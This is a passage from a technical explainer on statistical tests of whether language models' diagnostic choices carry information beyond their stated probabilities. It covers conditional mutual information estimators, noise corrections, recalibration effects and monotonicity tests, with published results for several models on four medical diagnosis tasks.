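Suppose such an agent treats a 5% chance of disease as if it were 13%, and its threshold is 10%. It will mostly test patients whom it believes to have a 5% risk, which looks like a mistake under the threshold formula. But among those patients, it is equally likely to test the ill and the healthy. The description still affects the choice only through the belief, so steps 1 to 4 still hold. The function w can have any shape, provided that the agent uses the same one for every patient.

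In the earlier example, a model gives an event a 60% chance and turns down a 2:1 bet on it. This is therefore not a violation. It would be a violation if the model accepted some such bets at 60% and declined others, and the accepted bets won more often than the declined ones would have.

### A hundred patients at 50%

Suppose a model reports a 50% chance of disease for each of 100 patients. When asked separately for a diagnosis, it answers "yes" for 50 of them and "no" for the other 50.

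| Diagnosis | Ill | Healthy | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| No | 10 | 40 | 20% |

Half the patients are ill, so the reports are perfectly calibrated. An agent that believed every patient had a 50% chance of being ill might say "yes" to half of them, for instance if it were indifferent and chose at random. Random choice would put about 25 ill patients in the "yes" group, give or take two or three, but this model put 40 there. It therefore sorted the patients using information that its 50% reports leave out.

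One way to measure the missing information is to see how much it improves an observer's forecasts. An observer who knows only the report can do no better than forecast 50% for every patient, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. If the observer also knows the diagnoses, the best forecasts are 80% for patients diagnosed "yes" and 20% for those diagnosed "no". The squared error is then 0.2² for the 80 patients whose diagnosis was right and 0.8² for the 20 whose diagnosis was wrong, which averages 0.16. Knowing the diagnoses therefore cuts the average squared error by 36%.

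Conditional mutual information measures the same leak in units of information. Its definition is

$$I(A;\theta \mid R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\Pr(A,\theta \mid R)}{\Pr(A \mid R)\,\Pr(\theta \mid R)}\right].$$

The fraction compares how often an action and an outcome occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. In the example, "yes" and ill occur together for 40% of patients, against the 25% one would expect from unrelated events, and the same goes for "no" and healthy. Each of the two mismatched combinations occurs for 10%, against an expected 25%. The average is

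$$0.8 \log\frac{0.40}{0.25} + 0.2 \log\frac{0.10}{0.25} \approx 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193.$$

The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. A fair coin toss has 0.693 nats of uncertainty, so the diagnoses remove about 28% of the uncertainty that remained after the reports. The quantity is never negative, and it is zero exactly when decision-sufficiency holds.

Smolin and Wilder use a simpler measure for choices between two actions. They compute the absolute covariance between action and outcome at each level of belief, then divide its average by the share of cases in which the event is true. In the example, the covariance is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15, and the score is 30%. They apply the measure to a belief inferred from many answers, not to a single report, and find average violations below 5% for highly capable models.

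### Estimating the information from near neighbours

Real reports are spread over many values, so a tester with 200 patients may have only two or three at exactly 37%. Grouping reports into bins would help, but patients in the same bin could still have different reports, and the boundaries would be arbitrary. Nearest-neighbour methods avoid fixed bins by forming a separate bin around each data point. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that these methods are appealing because they assume no particular form for the relationship and can detect nonlinear ones.

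Each row of the tester's table is a point with three coordinates: report, action and outcome. The method works as follows.

1. For each row i, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two rows is the largest of their differences in report, action and outcome. Yamin and colleagues set k to 3. With enough data, the nearest rows will nearly always have the same action and outcome as row i and a slightly different report.
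2. Count the rows within that distance of row i in the report alone, and call the count n(R). Count those within it in both report and action, n(A,R), and those within it in both report and outcome, n(θ,R).
3. Compute the row's score, ψ(k) − ψ(n(A,R)) − ψ(n(θ,R)) + ψ(n(R)), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large counts.
4. Average the scores over all rows.

The score is high when neighbouring rows share both the action and the outcome more often than they would if action and outcome were unrelated.

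Models tend to report round numbers, which complicates this. If dozens of patients have a report of exactly 0.50, the distance to the third neighbour may be zero. *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (2017) solves the problem when there is no third variable by replacing k with the number of rows at distance zero whenever the distance is zero. Mesner and Shalizi's *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) extends the approach to the conditional case, which applies to tests of language models, where the report is a number and the action and outcome are categories.

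In the hundred-patient example, every distance to the third neighbour is zero. For an ill patient with a "yes", the count that replaces k is 40, while n(A,R) and n(θ,R) are both 50 and n(R) is 100. With logarithms in place of ψ, the score is log(40 × 100 / (50 × 50)), or 0.47. For a mismatched patient, the count is 10 and the score is log(10 × 100 / (50 × 50)), or −0.92. The average score over the eighty matched and twenty mismatched patients is 0.193, as before.

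An estimate from a finite sample will rarely be exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large an estimate chance alone could produce. No theory gives the answer for samples of limited size, so Runge's *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (2017) offers a permutation test. The tester shuffles the actions among patients with similar reports, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. The shuffling preserves the link between report and action but removes any further link between action and outcome. If the original estimate exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the tester rejects decision-sufficiency. Shuffling across all patients would also break the link between report and action, so an honest model could fail the test.

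Yamin and colleagues instead resampled their data 500 times and checked whether the resulting 95% interval lay above zero. This interval shows how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, but not what the estimator would typically return for a model whose choices contain no information beyond its report. That value may itself be above zero.

### Estimating it by prediction

The other procedure generalizes the forecaster in the example. The tester trains one predictor to forecast the outcome from the report alone and another to forecast it from both the report and the action, then compares their errors on patients not used in training. If the second predictor has a smaller error, the action contained information that the report lacked. The result is a percentage, which is easier to interpret than a number of nats.

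Yamin and colleagues use random forests as predictors. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the report is above 0.35. To keep the trees from memorizing individual patients, the researchers limit each tree to at most six questions per case and require at least 10 rows of data in every final group.

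The test trains both predictors, including the one that uses only the report, because comparing a trained predictor with the raw report would penalize the model for bad calibration. The inflated model from the hypothetical clinic reports 60% when the risk is 30%. A predictor that had learned to correct this would outperform the raw report even without using the action. Training both predictors removes that advantage, so any remaining difference between them comes from the action.

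The two procedures err in different ways. If including the action improves forecasts for patients the predictor has never seen, by more than chance would explain, then the action contains information that the report leaves out. If forecasts don't improve, the result is less conclusive, because a forest trained on 200 patients or fewer may miss a real but complicated pattern. The nearest-neighbour estimate can in principle detect such patterns, but it isn't checked on unseen patients, so it may mistake chance patterns for real ones.

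### Results in four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied both procedures to all 16 pairs of model and task. The nearest-neighbour estimates, in nats, are the same in both versions of the paper.

| Task | GPT-5, high effort | GPT-5, minimal effort | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Fever | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
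| Crying | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

All 16 intervals lie above zero. Taken at face value, these results mean that every model fails the test on every task, because its diagnoses reveal something about the patients that its reported probabilities don't. Llama-4 Scout has by far the highest average, at 0.27 nats, and GPT-5 at high effort has the lowest, at 0.10.

The prediction results are more favorable to the models. In the later version, adding the action clearly improves the predictions in only about half of the 16 model-task pairs. Averaged over the four tasks, adding the action reduces the error by about 15% for Llama-4 Scout and about 5% for GPT-5 at high effort. Averaged over the four models, the reduction is about 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever.

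Both procedures put Llama-4 Scout well behind GPT-5 at high effort, but they disagree about the tasks. Heart disease has the larger prediction gain of the two tasks just mentioned, but the lowest average information estimate of all four, at 0.09 nats. The average estimate for the fever task is 0.19 nats, the same as for the hundred patients at 50%. Knowing the action cut the squared error by 36% for those patients, but by about 2% in the fever task.

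A gap this large is hard to explain by the difference in units. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.693 nats, so a true value of 0.19 would mean that the action removes at least 28% of the uncertainty about fever that the report leaves. A random forest could miss some of that information, but it would be surprising if it missed nearly all of it when its only inputs are a number and a three-way choice. Many of the nearest-neighbour estimates are probably too high instead. The 16 out of 16 result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and the clear prediction gains in about half the pairs are better evidence that the reports left something out.

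Even the prediction gains vary so much between tasks that a hospital couldn't assume a result from one would hold in another. Yamin and colleagues conclude that reported probabilities don't fully capture the information in a model's decisions, though the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That seems right for GPT-5 at high effort, because someone who knew its reported probabilities would, on average, have gained little by also seeing its diagnoses.

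### The February version tested the other direction

In February, Yamin and colleagues tested how much the true outcome helps to predict a language model's choice (yes, no or defer) when the model's report is already known. They compared a predictor that used only the report with one that used both the report and the outcome. They used CatBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. They scored the forecasts by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice the model made.

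Conditional mutual information is symmetrical, so in theory a leak can be detected from either direction, but the percentages may differ. Suppose a model reports 50% for 100 patients, half of them ill, and says "no" to just 10 of them, all healthy. The leak is 0.075 nats in both directions. That is 11% of the uncertainty about who is ill but 23% of the uncertainty about what the model will say, which is smaller because the model nearly always says "yes". The February percentages therefore can't be compared with the later ones to measure improvement or decline.

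The February version also included a comparison in which both predictors received the patient's description. The table shows the gain from adding the outcome, first without the description and then with it. An asterisk marks a gain whose 95% interval is not entirely above zero.

| Task | GPT-5, high effort | GPT-5, minimal effort | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 4.2%, 3.8% | 16.4%, 13.1% | 4.5%, 2.0% | 3.0%, 1.0%* |
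| Diabetes | 0.2%\*, 0.4%\* | 2.8%, 0.0%* | −2.4%*, 0.0% | 12.3%, −0.3%* |
| Fever | 4.7%, 2.3% | 12.7%, 9.5% | 22.8%, 15.8% | 8.4%, 4.8% |
| Crying | 11.5%, 9.3% | 14.8%, 4.9% | 0.9%*, 2.7% | 0.6%*, 2.8% |

The outcome helps in 12 of the 16 pairs both with and without the description, though not in the same 12. The gains are mostly smaller with the description, and the one for DeepSeek-R1 on diabetes is then about 0.01%.

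The two procedures also can't both be right about Llama-4 Scout on the crying task. Its information estimate is 0.42 nats, the highest of all. Uncertainty about a three-way choice is at most 1.10 nats, so knowing the outcome should improve the prediction of the model's action by at least 38%. The measured improvement is 0.6%, with an interval that includes zero.

Yamin and colleagues added the description to allow for preferences that differ between patients, such as a greater readiness to test the young. They interpreted the gains that remained after this addition as a mismatch between belief and decision that the context could not explain.

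That reading is hard to accept, because the models saw only each patient's description. Once the description is fixed, a model's choice can't depend on whether the patient is ill, even if the model is incoherent. If a predictor had learned everything about how the description affects the choice, adding the outcome wouldn't improve its predictions. The surviving gains are more likely to reflect what CatBoost failed to learn from a small sample of patients. A gain that disappears, like the 12.3% for Llama-4 Scout on diabetes, doesn't point to a preference about particular patients either. Any information in a choice must have come from the description, so a perfect control would remove the gain even if the report had left out information that affected the choice. The comparison without the description is therefore the one that tests decision-sufficiency.

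### Choosers that pass without using their reports

A model can pass without using the probability it reports. If it recommends the test for every patient, its action is the same for the ill and the healthy, so the action reveals nothing about who is ill. A model that tosses a coin for each patient also passes, and so would the program that assigns tests by the first letter of the surname, as long as surnames are unrelated to kidney disease. The conditional mutual information is zero in all three cases.

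A low score is therefore ambiguous. GPT-5 at minimal effort has the lowest information estimate of the 16, 0.02 nats for diabetes. This could mean its reports contain nearly all the information its diagnoses do, or that it gave nearly all patients the same diagnosis. A tester can distinguish these by checking how often the model took each action and whether its reports help predict those actions.

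Very accurate reports also guarantee a pass. Suppose a model always reports the exact probability of disease given everything in the description. Every patient with a report of 30% then has a 30% chance of being ill, so sorting those patients by anything else in their descriptions can't separate the ill from the healthy. The model could perversely test only the patients with the lowest reported risk and still satisfy decision-sufficiency, though it would violate monotonicity.

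A model with badly calibrated reports can still pass, but accuracy and sufficiency are linked. The more of the description's information a report captures, the less is left for the action to reveal. Some of the difference between the models in these tasks may therefore come from the accuracy of their reports and have little to do with how they choose. Llama-4 Scout's reports were the least accurate of the four models', which left more for its diagnoses to reveal.

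## When a failed sufficiency test is a false alarm

A model can fail the sufficiency test even if it acts on exactly the belief it tries to report. The proof that an honest agent passes assumes that the report equals the belief in every case. But real reports change when a tester repeats the question, typically by about 10 percentage points in the four diagnosis tasks. Errors in the statistics can also make an honest model appear to leave something out of its report.

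### One wrong report in ten

Consider an invented model that gives half its patients a 20% chance of disease and the other half 80%, and is right about both groups. It diagnoses the disease in exactly the patients at 80%. Asked for a probability, it usually states its belief, but one time in ten, at random, it states the other value. With 1,000 patients, a tester would see this:

| Report | Diagnosis | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
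|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | 450 | 360 | 80% |
| 80% | No | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 20% | Yes | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 20% | No | 450 | 90 | 20% |

Of the 500 patients with a report of 80%, 370 (74%) are ill. An observer who knows only the report should therefore forecast 74% or 26%, depending on the report, with an average squared error of 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. An observer who also knows the diagnosis can ignore the report and forecast 80% or 20%, depending on the diagnosis, which lowers the error by 16.8%, to 0.16. The conditional mutual information is about 0.073 nats.

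Llama-4 Scout's published results for heart disease are much the same, with a prediction gain of 14.6% and an estimate of 0.072 nats. These results are consistent with both a model that withholds information and one that occasionally misstates its belief. Yamin and colleagues do not discuss reporting noise as a cause of failure, so this objection is an inference from their figures, not a published criticism.

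The failure is real in the sense that a doctor who saw only one report would learn something more from the diagnosis. But the doctor could have gotten the same information by asking the model for the probability a few more times. Taking the majority of three reports lowers the gain from seeing the diagnosis to 5.8%, and taking the majority of five lowers it to 1.9%, because the majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time.

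Noise in the choice is harmless by comparison. If the model always reported its belief but gave a random diagnosis one time in ten, the diagnosis would be a less reliable guide to who was ill, but it would still add no information beyond the report.

### How much noise real reports contain

The invented model's repeated reports on one patient have a standard deviation of 18 points, which is noisier than most real models' reports. A second invented model has a more typical amount of noise. Its beliefs are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, all equally common and correct, and it diagnoses disease when its belief is 60% or higher. Each report is 10 points above or below the belief, at random.

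The diagnosis now helps only for the quarter of patients for whom the report is 50%, which could come from a belief of 40% or 60%. Knowing the diagnosis lowers the average squared error by only 1.2%, from 0.2075 to 0.205.

The published gains for heart disease are much larger:

| Model | Spread of repeated reports, in points | Prediction gain from the diagnosis | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 5.9 | 9.9% | 2.9% to 17.8% |
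| GPT-5, minimal effort | 7.9 | 18.4% | 1.0% to 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.8 | 22.4% | 9.6% to 33.0% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.9 | 14.6% | 6.2% to 22.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 has the largest gain, though its reports have about half the spread of Llama-4 Scout's. If noise were the main cause, the models with the steadiest reports should have the smallest gains. Rare large errors have more effect than constant small ones, but even if the first invented model made large errors just often enough to produce a spread of 8 points, its gain would be under 4%. The same noise would have more effect on a model whose beliefs fell in a narrow range. Still, random noise probably explains only a minor part of the heart-disease result, at least for DeepSeek-R1.

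Repeating the question also can't reveal an error that all the answers share. Llama-4 Scout's repeated reports on diabetes have a spread of only 4 points, yet its diagnoses improve the forecasts by between 21% and 39%. When the same model was told that its reports would be scored by squared error, its diabetes reports moved by 25 points. Five answers to the same wording could all contain any distortion that wording causes. Rounding can also go undetected, because a model that believes 47% for one patient and 53% for another, but rounds both to 50%, will report 50% however often the tester asks. These are defects in the report, but they don't show that the model is concealing anything.

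### When averaging is the wrong remedy

Averaging a model's answers across runs makes sense if they are noisy reports of one belief. But in the branching experiments by Smolin and Wilder, the reasoning a model had written accounted for about half the variation in its reports on a given case. If each run forms its own belief and acts on it, the average may not match the belief in any run, and averaging can itself make the sufficiency test fail.

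Suppose there are two kinds of patients, with 100 of each. For the first kind, the model's belief about the chance of disease is 50% in every run. For the second kind, it is 10% in half the runs and 90% in the other half. The model recommends a test whenever its belief in that run is at least 20%. Seventy patients of the first kind and 30 of the second are actually ill.

Within a run, the report determines the choice, so the choice can't add any information to it. But each patient's average report across runs is 50%. The model tests all the patients of the first kind and half of the second. Of the 150 patients it tests, 85 are ill (57%), and of the 50 it doesn't test, 15 are ill (30%). A tester who used the averages would wrongly conclude that the model acted on information missing from its reports.

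The solution is to average within a run, using the branching design. Several copies of the run are asked for the probability, and another is asked to make the choice. Averaging the stated probabilities reduces the noise in stating a belief but keeps the differences between runs. Another option is to infer one belief from many different kinds of answer, though this requires its own assumptions.

### A second report as an instrument

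Economists have the same problem when they measure people's attitudes. *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2019) explains that controlling for a noisy measure of attitudes to risk removes only part of their influence, and some of the rest may look like the effect of another variable. Gillen and colleagues corrected for measurement error in repeated surveys of Caltech students, who were paid according to their answers, and the results of three classic experiments changed substantially. In a sufficiency test, the report is the noisy control and the action is the other variable.

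Their remedy is to elicit the quantity twice and use one answer as an instrument for the other, which means using it to isolate the part of the first answer that isn't noise. The second invented model shows how this works. Let R₁ and R₂ be two of its reports on a patient, and let A be 1 for a diagnosis of disease and 0 otherwise. An ordinary regression of the outcome on R₁ and A gives

$$\text{forecast} = 0.15 + 0.5\,R_1 + 0.2\,A.$$

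Among cases with the same report, a diagnosis of disease seems to add 20 percentage points to the risk, even though the model acts only on its belief. The noise has halved the coefficient on the report, which should be 1, and the regression attributes some of the difference to the diagnosis.

The variance of R₁ is 0.06, of which 0.05 comes from the belief and 0.01 from noise. The errors in the two reports are unrelated, so the covariance between R₁ and R₂ contains only the 0.05. The instrumental method uses this covariance where ordinary regression uses the variance. The coefficients β on the report and γ on the diagnosis then solve

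$$0.05\,\beta + 0.10\,\gamma = 0.05, \qquad 0.10\,\beta + 0.25\,\gamma = 0.10,$$

which gives β = 1 and γ = 0. The apparent leak has gone.

With 200 patients, the correction raises the standard error of γ from about 0.11 to about 0.19, so the corrected test would often miss a real leak of 30 points. Instrumental estimates are also biased in finite samples, although the bias disappears as the sample grows. In *Embrace the Noise*, Dong and Millimet (2023) compare instrumental estimates with ordinary regression and argue that ignoring measurement error in a control is sometimes acceptable.

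The errors must also be unrelated, so the tester should word the second question differently. The method still fails for the first invented model, because that model's diagnosis completely reveals its belief. Once the diagnosis is known, the two reports are unrelated, so the equations have no unique solution.

The standard version also assumes that risk rises linearly with the belief. If the true relationship is curved, the curvature may show up in the regression as an effect of the action. *Causal Inference with Treatment Measurement Error* (2022) offers a method that uses repeated measurements to handle curved relationships. One example studies the effect of family income on children's cognitive development, using reported income in two consecutive years as two measurements of true income.

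### Five rows for one patient

Nearest-neighbour estimates of conditional mutual information require independent rows of data, as Mesner and Shalizi state in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables*. In the diagnosis study, each patient's five rows share one outcome, so they are not independent. Yamin and colleagues say they kept these rows together for the random forest, but do not say so for the nearest-neighbour estimate.

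A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model reports only multiples of 5%, so that it uses about 20 different values, and chooses among three actions. Many rows then tie exactly, and the estimate is close to a direct calculation from the counts in each combination of report, action and outcome. Mesner and Shalizi warn that such calculations can be badly biased in small samples, especially with many categories. If nothing leaks, standard theory puts the average estimate at about

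$$\frac{m\,(k_A-1)(k_\theta-1)}{2n},$$

where m is the number of different reports, k_A and k_θ are the numbers of actions and outcomes, and n is the number of independent patients. With 1,000 independent patients, this is 0.02 nats. With 200, it is 0.10.

If the model repeated itself exactly in all five attempts, the 1,000 rows would contain no more evidence than 200, and its estimate would average 0.10 nats even with no leak. Real repetitions vary, so the actual bias is probably smaller. But seven of the 16 published estimates are below 0.10, and bias could explain estimates of that size without any leak.

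A bootstrap doesn't solve this problem. The published intervals are symmetrical around the estimates, so any upward bias in an estimate moves its interval up too. Resampling also duplicates rows. A row drawn twice has a neighbour with exactly the same report, action and outcome, and the estimator counts such close matches as evidence of a leak. Mesner and Shalizi mention the bootstrap as a possible way to approximate the estimator's unknown sampling distribution, but warn that each row's score depends on its neighbours.

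A permutation test accounts for the bias because the shuffled estimates share it, as long as the tester moves each patient's five choices together. For confidence intervals, the tester should resample whole patients. Smolin and Wilder did this in their sufficiency test, resampling cases 2,000 times and re-estimating all the relationships each time.

The bias can also produce a false pass. Mesner and Shalizi prove that, in a sample of fixed size, their estimate shrinks towards zero as the number of conditioning variables grows. A tester who conditions on 20 separate reports instead of their average, or on every detail in the patient's description, could therefore pass a model that leaves information out.

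### The limits of any test

Better statistics can't remove the problem entirely. Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that if a test of conditional independence for continuous variables raises false alarms at most 5% of the time for every possible distribution without a leak, it also detects any particular leak at most 5% of the time.

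A continuous report almost never takes the same value twice, so a tester has to compare patients with similar reports. But the model's choices and the patients' risk could both change sharply between reports of 37.1% and 37.2%, and no finite sample can rule out every such pattern. A test therefore has to assume that choices and risk change smoothly enough for similar reports to be comparable.

Decision thresholds can break that assumption. Suppose a tester groups all reports from 30% to 50%, and an honest, calibrated model recommends the test at 40% and above. Within the group, patients for whom the model recommends the test have an average risk of about 45%, and the others about 35%. The choice seems to add information about risk only because the tester discarded the exact reports by grouping them. Shuffling choices among patients with similar reports can fail for the same reason if "similar"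 is defined too loosely.

If the model reports the same round number, such as 40%, for many patients, the tester can compare choices and outcomes among them without assuming anything about patients with slightly different reported probabilities.

Shah and Peters propose a test in which the tester predicts the action from the report, separately predicts the outcome from the report, and checks whether the errors in the two predictions are correlated. The test is reliable under an explicit assumption that both predictions are accurate enough. It can miss a leak that runs in opposite directions at low and high reports, because the positive and negative correlations may cancel.

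### Why recalibration made the results worse

Yamin and colleagues tested whether bad calibration could explain the failures. They repeated the nearest-neighbour test after adjusting each model's reports with isotonic regression, which replaces the reports with the best-fitting values that never decrease as the original report rises. The estimate rose in 15 of the 16 pairs, and the overall average increased from 0.16 to 0.24 nats.

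| Task | GPT-5, high effort | GPT-5, minimal effort | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.08 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.07 → 0.19 | 0.07 → 0.10 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 → 0.03 | 0.02 → 0.03 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.27 → 0.45 |
| Fever | 0.09 → 0.11 | 0.14 → 0.19 | 0.21 → 0.24 | 0.33 → 0.56 |
| Crying | 0.19 → 0.20 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.21 | 0.42 → 0.59 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that miscalibration alone doesn't explain the failures. They attribute the remaining dependence to a structural mismatch between the reports and whatever internal representations guide the models' decisions.

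A simpler explanation for the rise is that recalibration merges some reports, though this is an inference from how the method works, not a published criticism. Decision-sufficiency does not require calibration. If recalibration gave each distinct report its own new value, it would only relabel the reports, and the true conditional mutual information would stay the same. But isotonic regression often gives several different reports the same new value, and a choice can then give information about which original report the patient had.

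Suppose an honest model reports a 40% chance of disease for 100 patients and 60% for another 100, and diagnoses disease only in the second group. If 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are ill, the model's beliefs are in the wrong order. It still passes the original test because everyone with the same report gets the same diagnosis. Isotonic regression can't let the fitted risk fall as the report rises, so it assigns 50% to all 200 patients. Among these patients, 60% of those not diagnosed with disease are ill, compared with 40% of those diagnosed, so recalibration has created a leak of 0.02 nats.

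Merging can't explain the whole rise, however. The heart-disease cases have correct probabilities spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. For such cases, the most that a patient's description can reveal about the outcome is

$$\log 2 + \int_0^1 \big[p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)\big]\,dp = 0.693 - 0.5 = 0.193 \text{ nats}.$$

The models were given only the description, so their reports and diagnoses together can't contain more information than the description does. The recalibrated estimates for GPT-5 are 0.33 and 0.31. Neither merging nor a mismatch inside the model could produce a true value that high, so they must be too large. If the other three tasks drew their cases in the same way, five of the original estimates would also be above the maximum.

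We can therefore conclude little about the models from the recalibration result. A real leak could explain why they fail the test after recalibration, but the size of the increase is not evidence of one.

### Telling hidden information from noise

If a model fails the test, the tester can run these checks, listed roughly from least to most work. They come from the published precautions and the calculations above, and no study has yet applied all of them.

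1. Generate artificial choices that depend only on the reports, at the frequencies with which the model actually chose, and run the whole analysis on them. If these choices fail too, the fault lies in the statistics.
2. Keep each patient's rows together in every split, shuffle and resample. Then repeat the test with one row per patient.
3. Compare the estimate with the maximum that the descriptions could reveal. An estimate above the maximum is certainly too high.
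4. See whether the choice improves forecasts for patients left out of the fitting. If it does so reliably, the single report is missing something, though possibly only because of noise.
5. Take the report and the choice from copies of the same reasoning. If the leak disappears, different runs had probably formed different beliefs.
6. Average one, five and then twenty reports from each copied passage of reasoning. A leak that shrinks towards zero is noise in stating the belief, while one that levels off is information that the reports consistently omit.
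7. Repeat the test with a differently worded probability question. If the leak survives only one wording, that wording is at fault. If it survives them all, the model's choices probably do use information that it doesn't put into its stated probabilities.

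## Testing whether choices move in step with stated probabilities

Suppose a model recommends the kidney test for every patient it gives a 10% or 50% chance of disease, but advises against it for every patient it gives a 30% chance. It passes the sufficiency test, because patients with the same stated probability all get the same advice. But someone who believed these probabilities would have no reason to choose this way, because if a 10% chance is high enough to justify the test, a 30% chance is too. The model violates monotonicity, the requirement that its choices move in step with its stated probabilities.

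### Two actions

Take a perturbed utility maximizer, the agent that mostly takes the better option, and give it two patients. It believes that the first is ill with probability p and the second with a higher probability p′. Write q and q′ for its choice probabilities in the two cases, and v and v′ for the expected utilities of its actions. The agent could have used q′ for the first patient and q for the second. Since it did neither,

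$$v\cdot q - C(q) \ge v\cdot q' - C(q'), \qquad v'\cdot q' - C(q') \ge v'\cdot q - C(q).$$

The dot means multiplying the two numbers for each action and adding up the results. When we add the two inequalities, the penalties cancel:

$$(v'-v)\cdot(q'-q) \ge 0.$$

The expected utility of action a at belief p is u(a,0) + p·d_a. The action's tilt, d_a = u(a,1) − u(a,0), is how much more the action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. If a missed case has a utility of −4, a false alarm −1 and a correct choice 0, testing has a tilt of 1 and not testing has a tilt of −4.

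Moving from p to p′ changes each expected utility by (p′ − p)d_a. With only two actions, whatever probability one gains the other loses, so the inequality becomes

$$(p'-p)\,(d_{\text{test}}-d_{\text{no test}})\,(q'_{\text{test}}-q_{\text{test}}) \ge 0.$$

The first two factors are positive, so the probability of testing can't fall as the belief rises. The cost ratio affects only the size of the middle factor, so a tester doesn't need to know the ratio.

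### Why deferral can rise and then fall

With three actions, a sensible agent can break the rule that each action's probability should move in one direction. Suppose the agent follows the logit rule, with a loss of 10 units for a wrong diagnosis and 3 for deferring.

| Believed chance of disease | No | Defer | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 12% | under 1% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 11% | 79% | 11% |
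| 70% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | under 1% | 12% | 88% |

Deferral peaks at intermediate probabilities, where a diagnosis is most likely to be wrong. A test that required deferral to rise or fall steadily with the stated probability would reject an agent that is behaving well.

### Cyclic monotonicity

The general condition compares whole lists of choice probabilities. Take any beliefs b₁ to b_M, with choice probabilities q₁ to q_M and expected utilities v₁ to v_M. Now pass each list of choice probabilities on to the next belief, and the last list back to the first belief. Cyclic monotonicity requires that this swap never raise the total expected utility:

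$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\cdot q_m \;\ge\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\cdot q_{m-1}, \qquad q_0 = q_M.$$

The proof extends the argument for two patients. The agent chose q_m at belief b_m when q_{m−1} was also available, so

$$v_m\cdot q_m - C(q_m) \ge v_m\cdot q_{m-1} - C(q_{m-1}).$$

Adding these inequalities for all M beliefs puts every list's penalty on both sides exactly once. The penalties cancel and leave the condition.

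Comparing beliefs two at a time isn't always enough. Suppose a patient has one of three diseases, A, B or C, and the right treatment is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. When an agent is sure of A, it treats for A 40% of the time and for B 60% of the time. When sure of B, it treats for B 40% and C 60%, and when sure of C, it treats for C 40% and A 60%. Swapping its behaviour between any two of these beliefs lowers their combined expected value from 0.8 to 0.6, so every pairwise check passes. But the total across all three beliefs rises from 1.2 to 1.8 if the agent uses its behaviour for C when sure of A, its behaviour for A when sure of B, and its behaviour for B when sure of C. The agent therefore can't be a perturbed utility maximizer with those values.

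For a yes/no outcome, the condition becomes much simpler. The u(a,0) terms contribute the same amount to both sides and drop out. What remains depends only on the average tilt of the agent's choices,

$$T(p) = \sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a,$$

and for two beliefs it reduces to (p′ − p)(T(p′) − T(p)) ≥ 0. The average tilt must never fall as the belief rises. Longer cycles add no further requirement, because a sum of products is largest when the bigger numbers in one list multiply the bigger numbers in the other. In the deferral example, if we rescale the tilts to 0 for "no", 0.5 for deferral and 1 for "yes", the average tilt climbs from 0.06 to 0.26, 0.50, 0.74 and 0.94, although deferral itself rises and falls.

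### From five bins to a margin

The tester doesn't know the tilts, so the test checks whether any tilts would make the model's choices monotone. Yamin and colleagues run this test with the reports grouped into five bins.

1. Sort the rows of the table by reported probability into five bins, and compute the share of each action in each bin.
2. Fix a scale for the tilts. Adding the same number to all of them or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't affect whether the average tilt rises, so let the lowest tilt be 0 and the highest 1.
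3. For any candidate tilts, compute the average tilt in each bin and the four changes from one bin to the next. The smallest of the four changes is the margin for those tilts.
4. Find the tilts with the largest margin.

The last step is a linear program, a standard type of problem that a computer solves almost instantly. With q_{k,a} for the share of action a in bin k, it is

$$\max_{d,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a d_a\,(q_{k+1,a}-q_{k,a}) \ge t \;\;(k=1,\dots,4), \qquad 0\le d_a\le 1,$$

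with one tilt fixed at 0 and another at 1. The tester solves it for each way of choosing those two actions, of which there are six when the model has three options, and keeps the best result. A positive margin means that some preferences make the average tilt rise at every step. A negative margin means that none do.

Three bins are enough to show the calculation.

| Reports | No | Defer | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
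| Low | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If "no" has a tilt of 0, "yes" a tilt of 1 and deferral an unknown tilt d, the average tilt rises by 0.2 + 0.3d from the low bin to the middle one and by 0.5 − 0.3d from the middle to the high one. Raising d increases the first rise and decreases the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at d = 0.5. Both rises are then 0.35, so the margin is 0.35. The other ways of fixing the lowest and highest tilts give a margin of at most 0.2.

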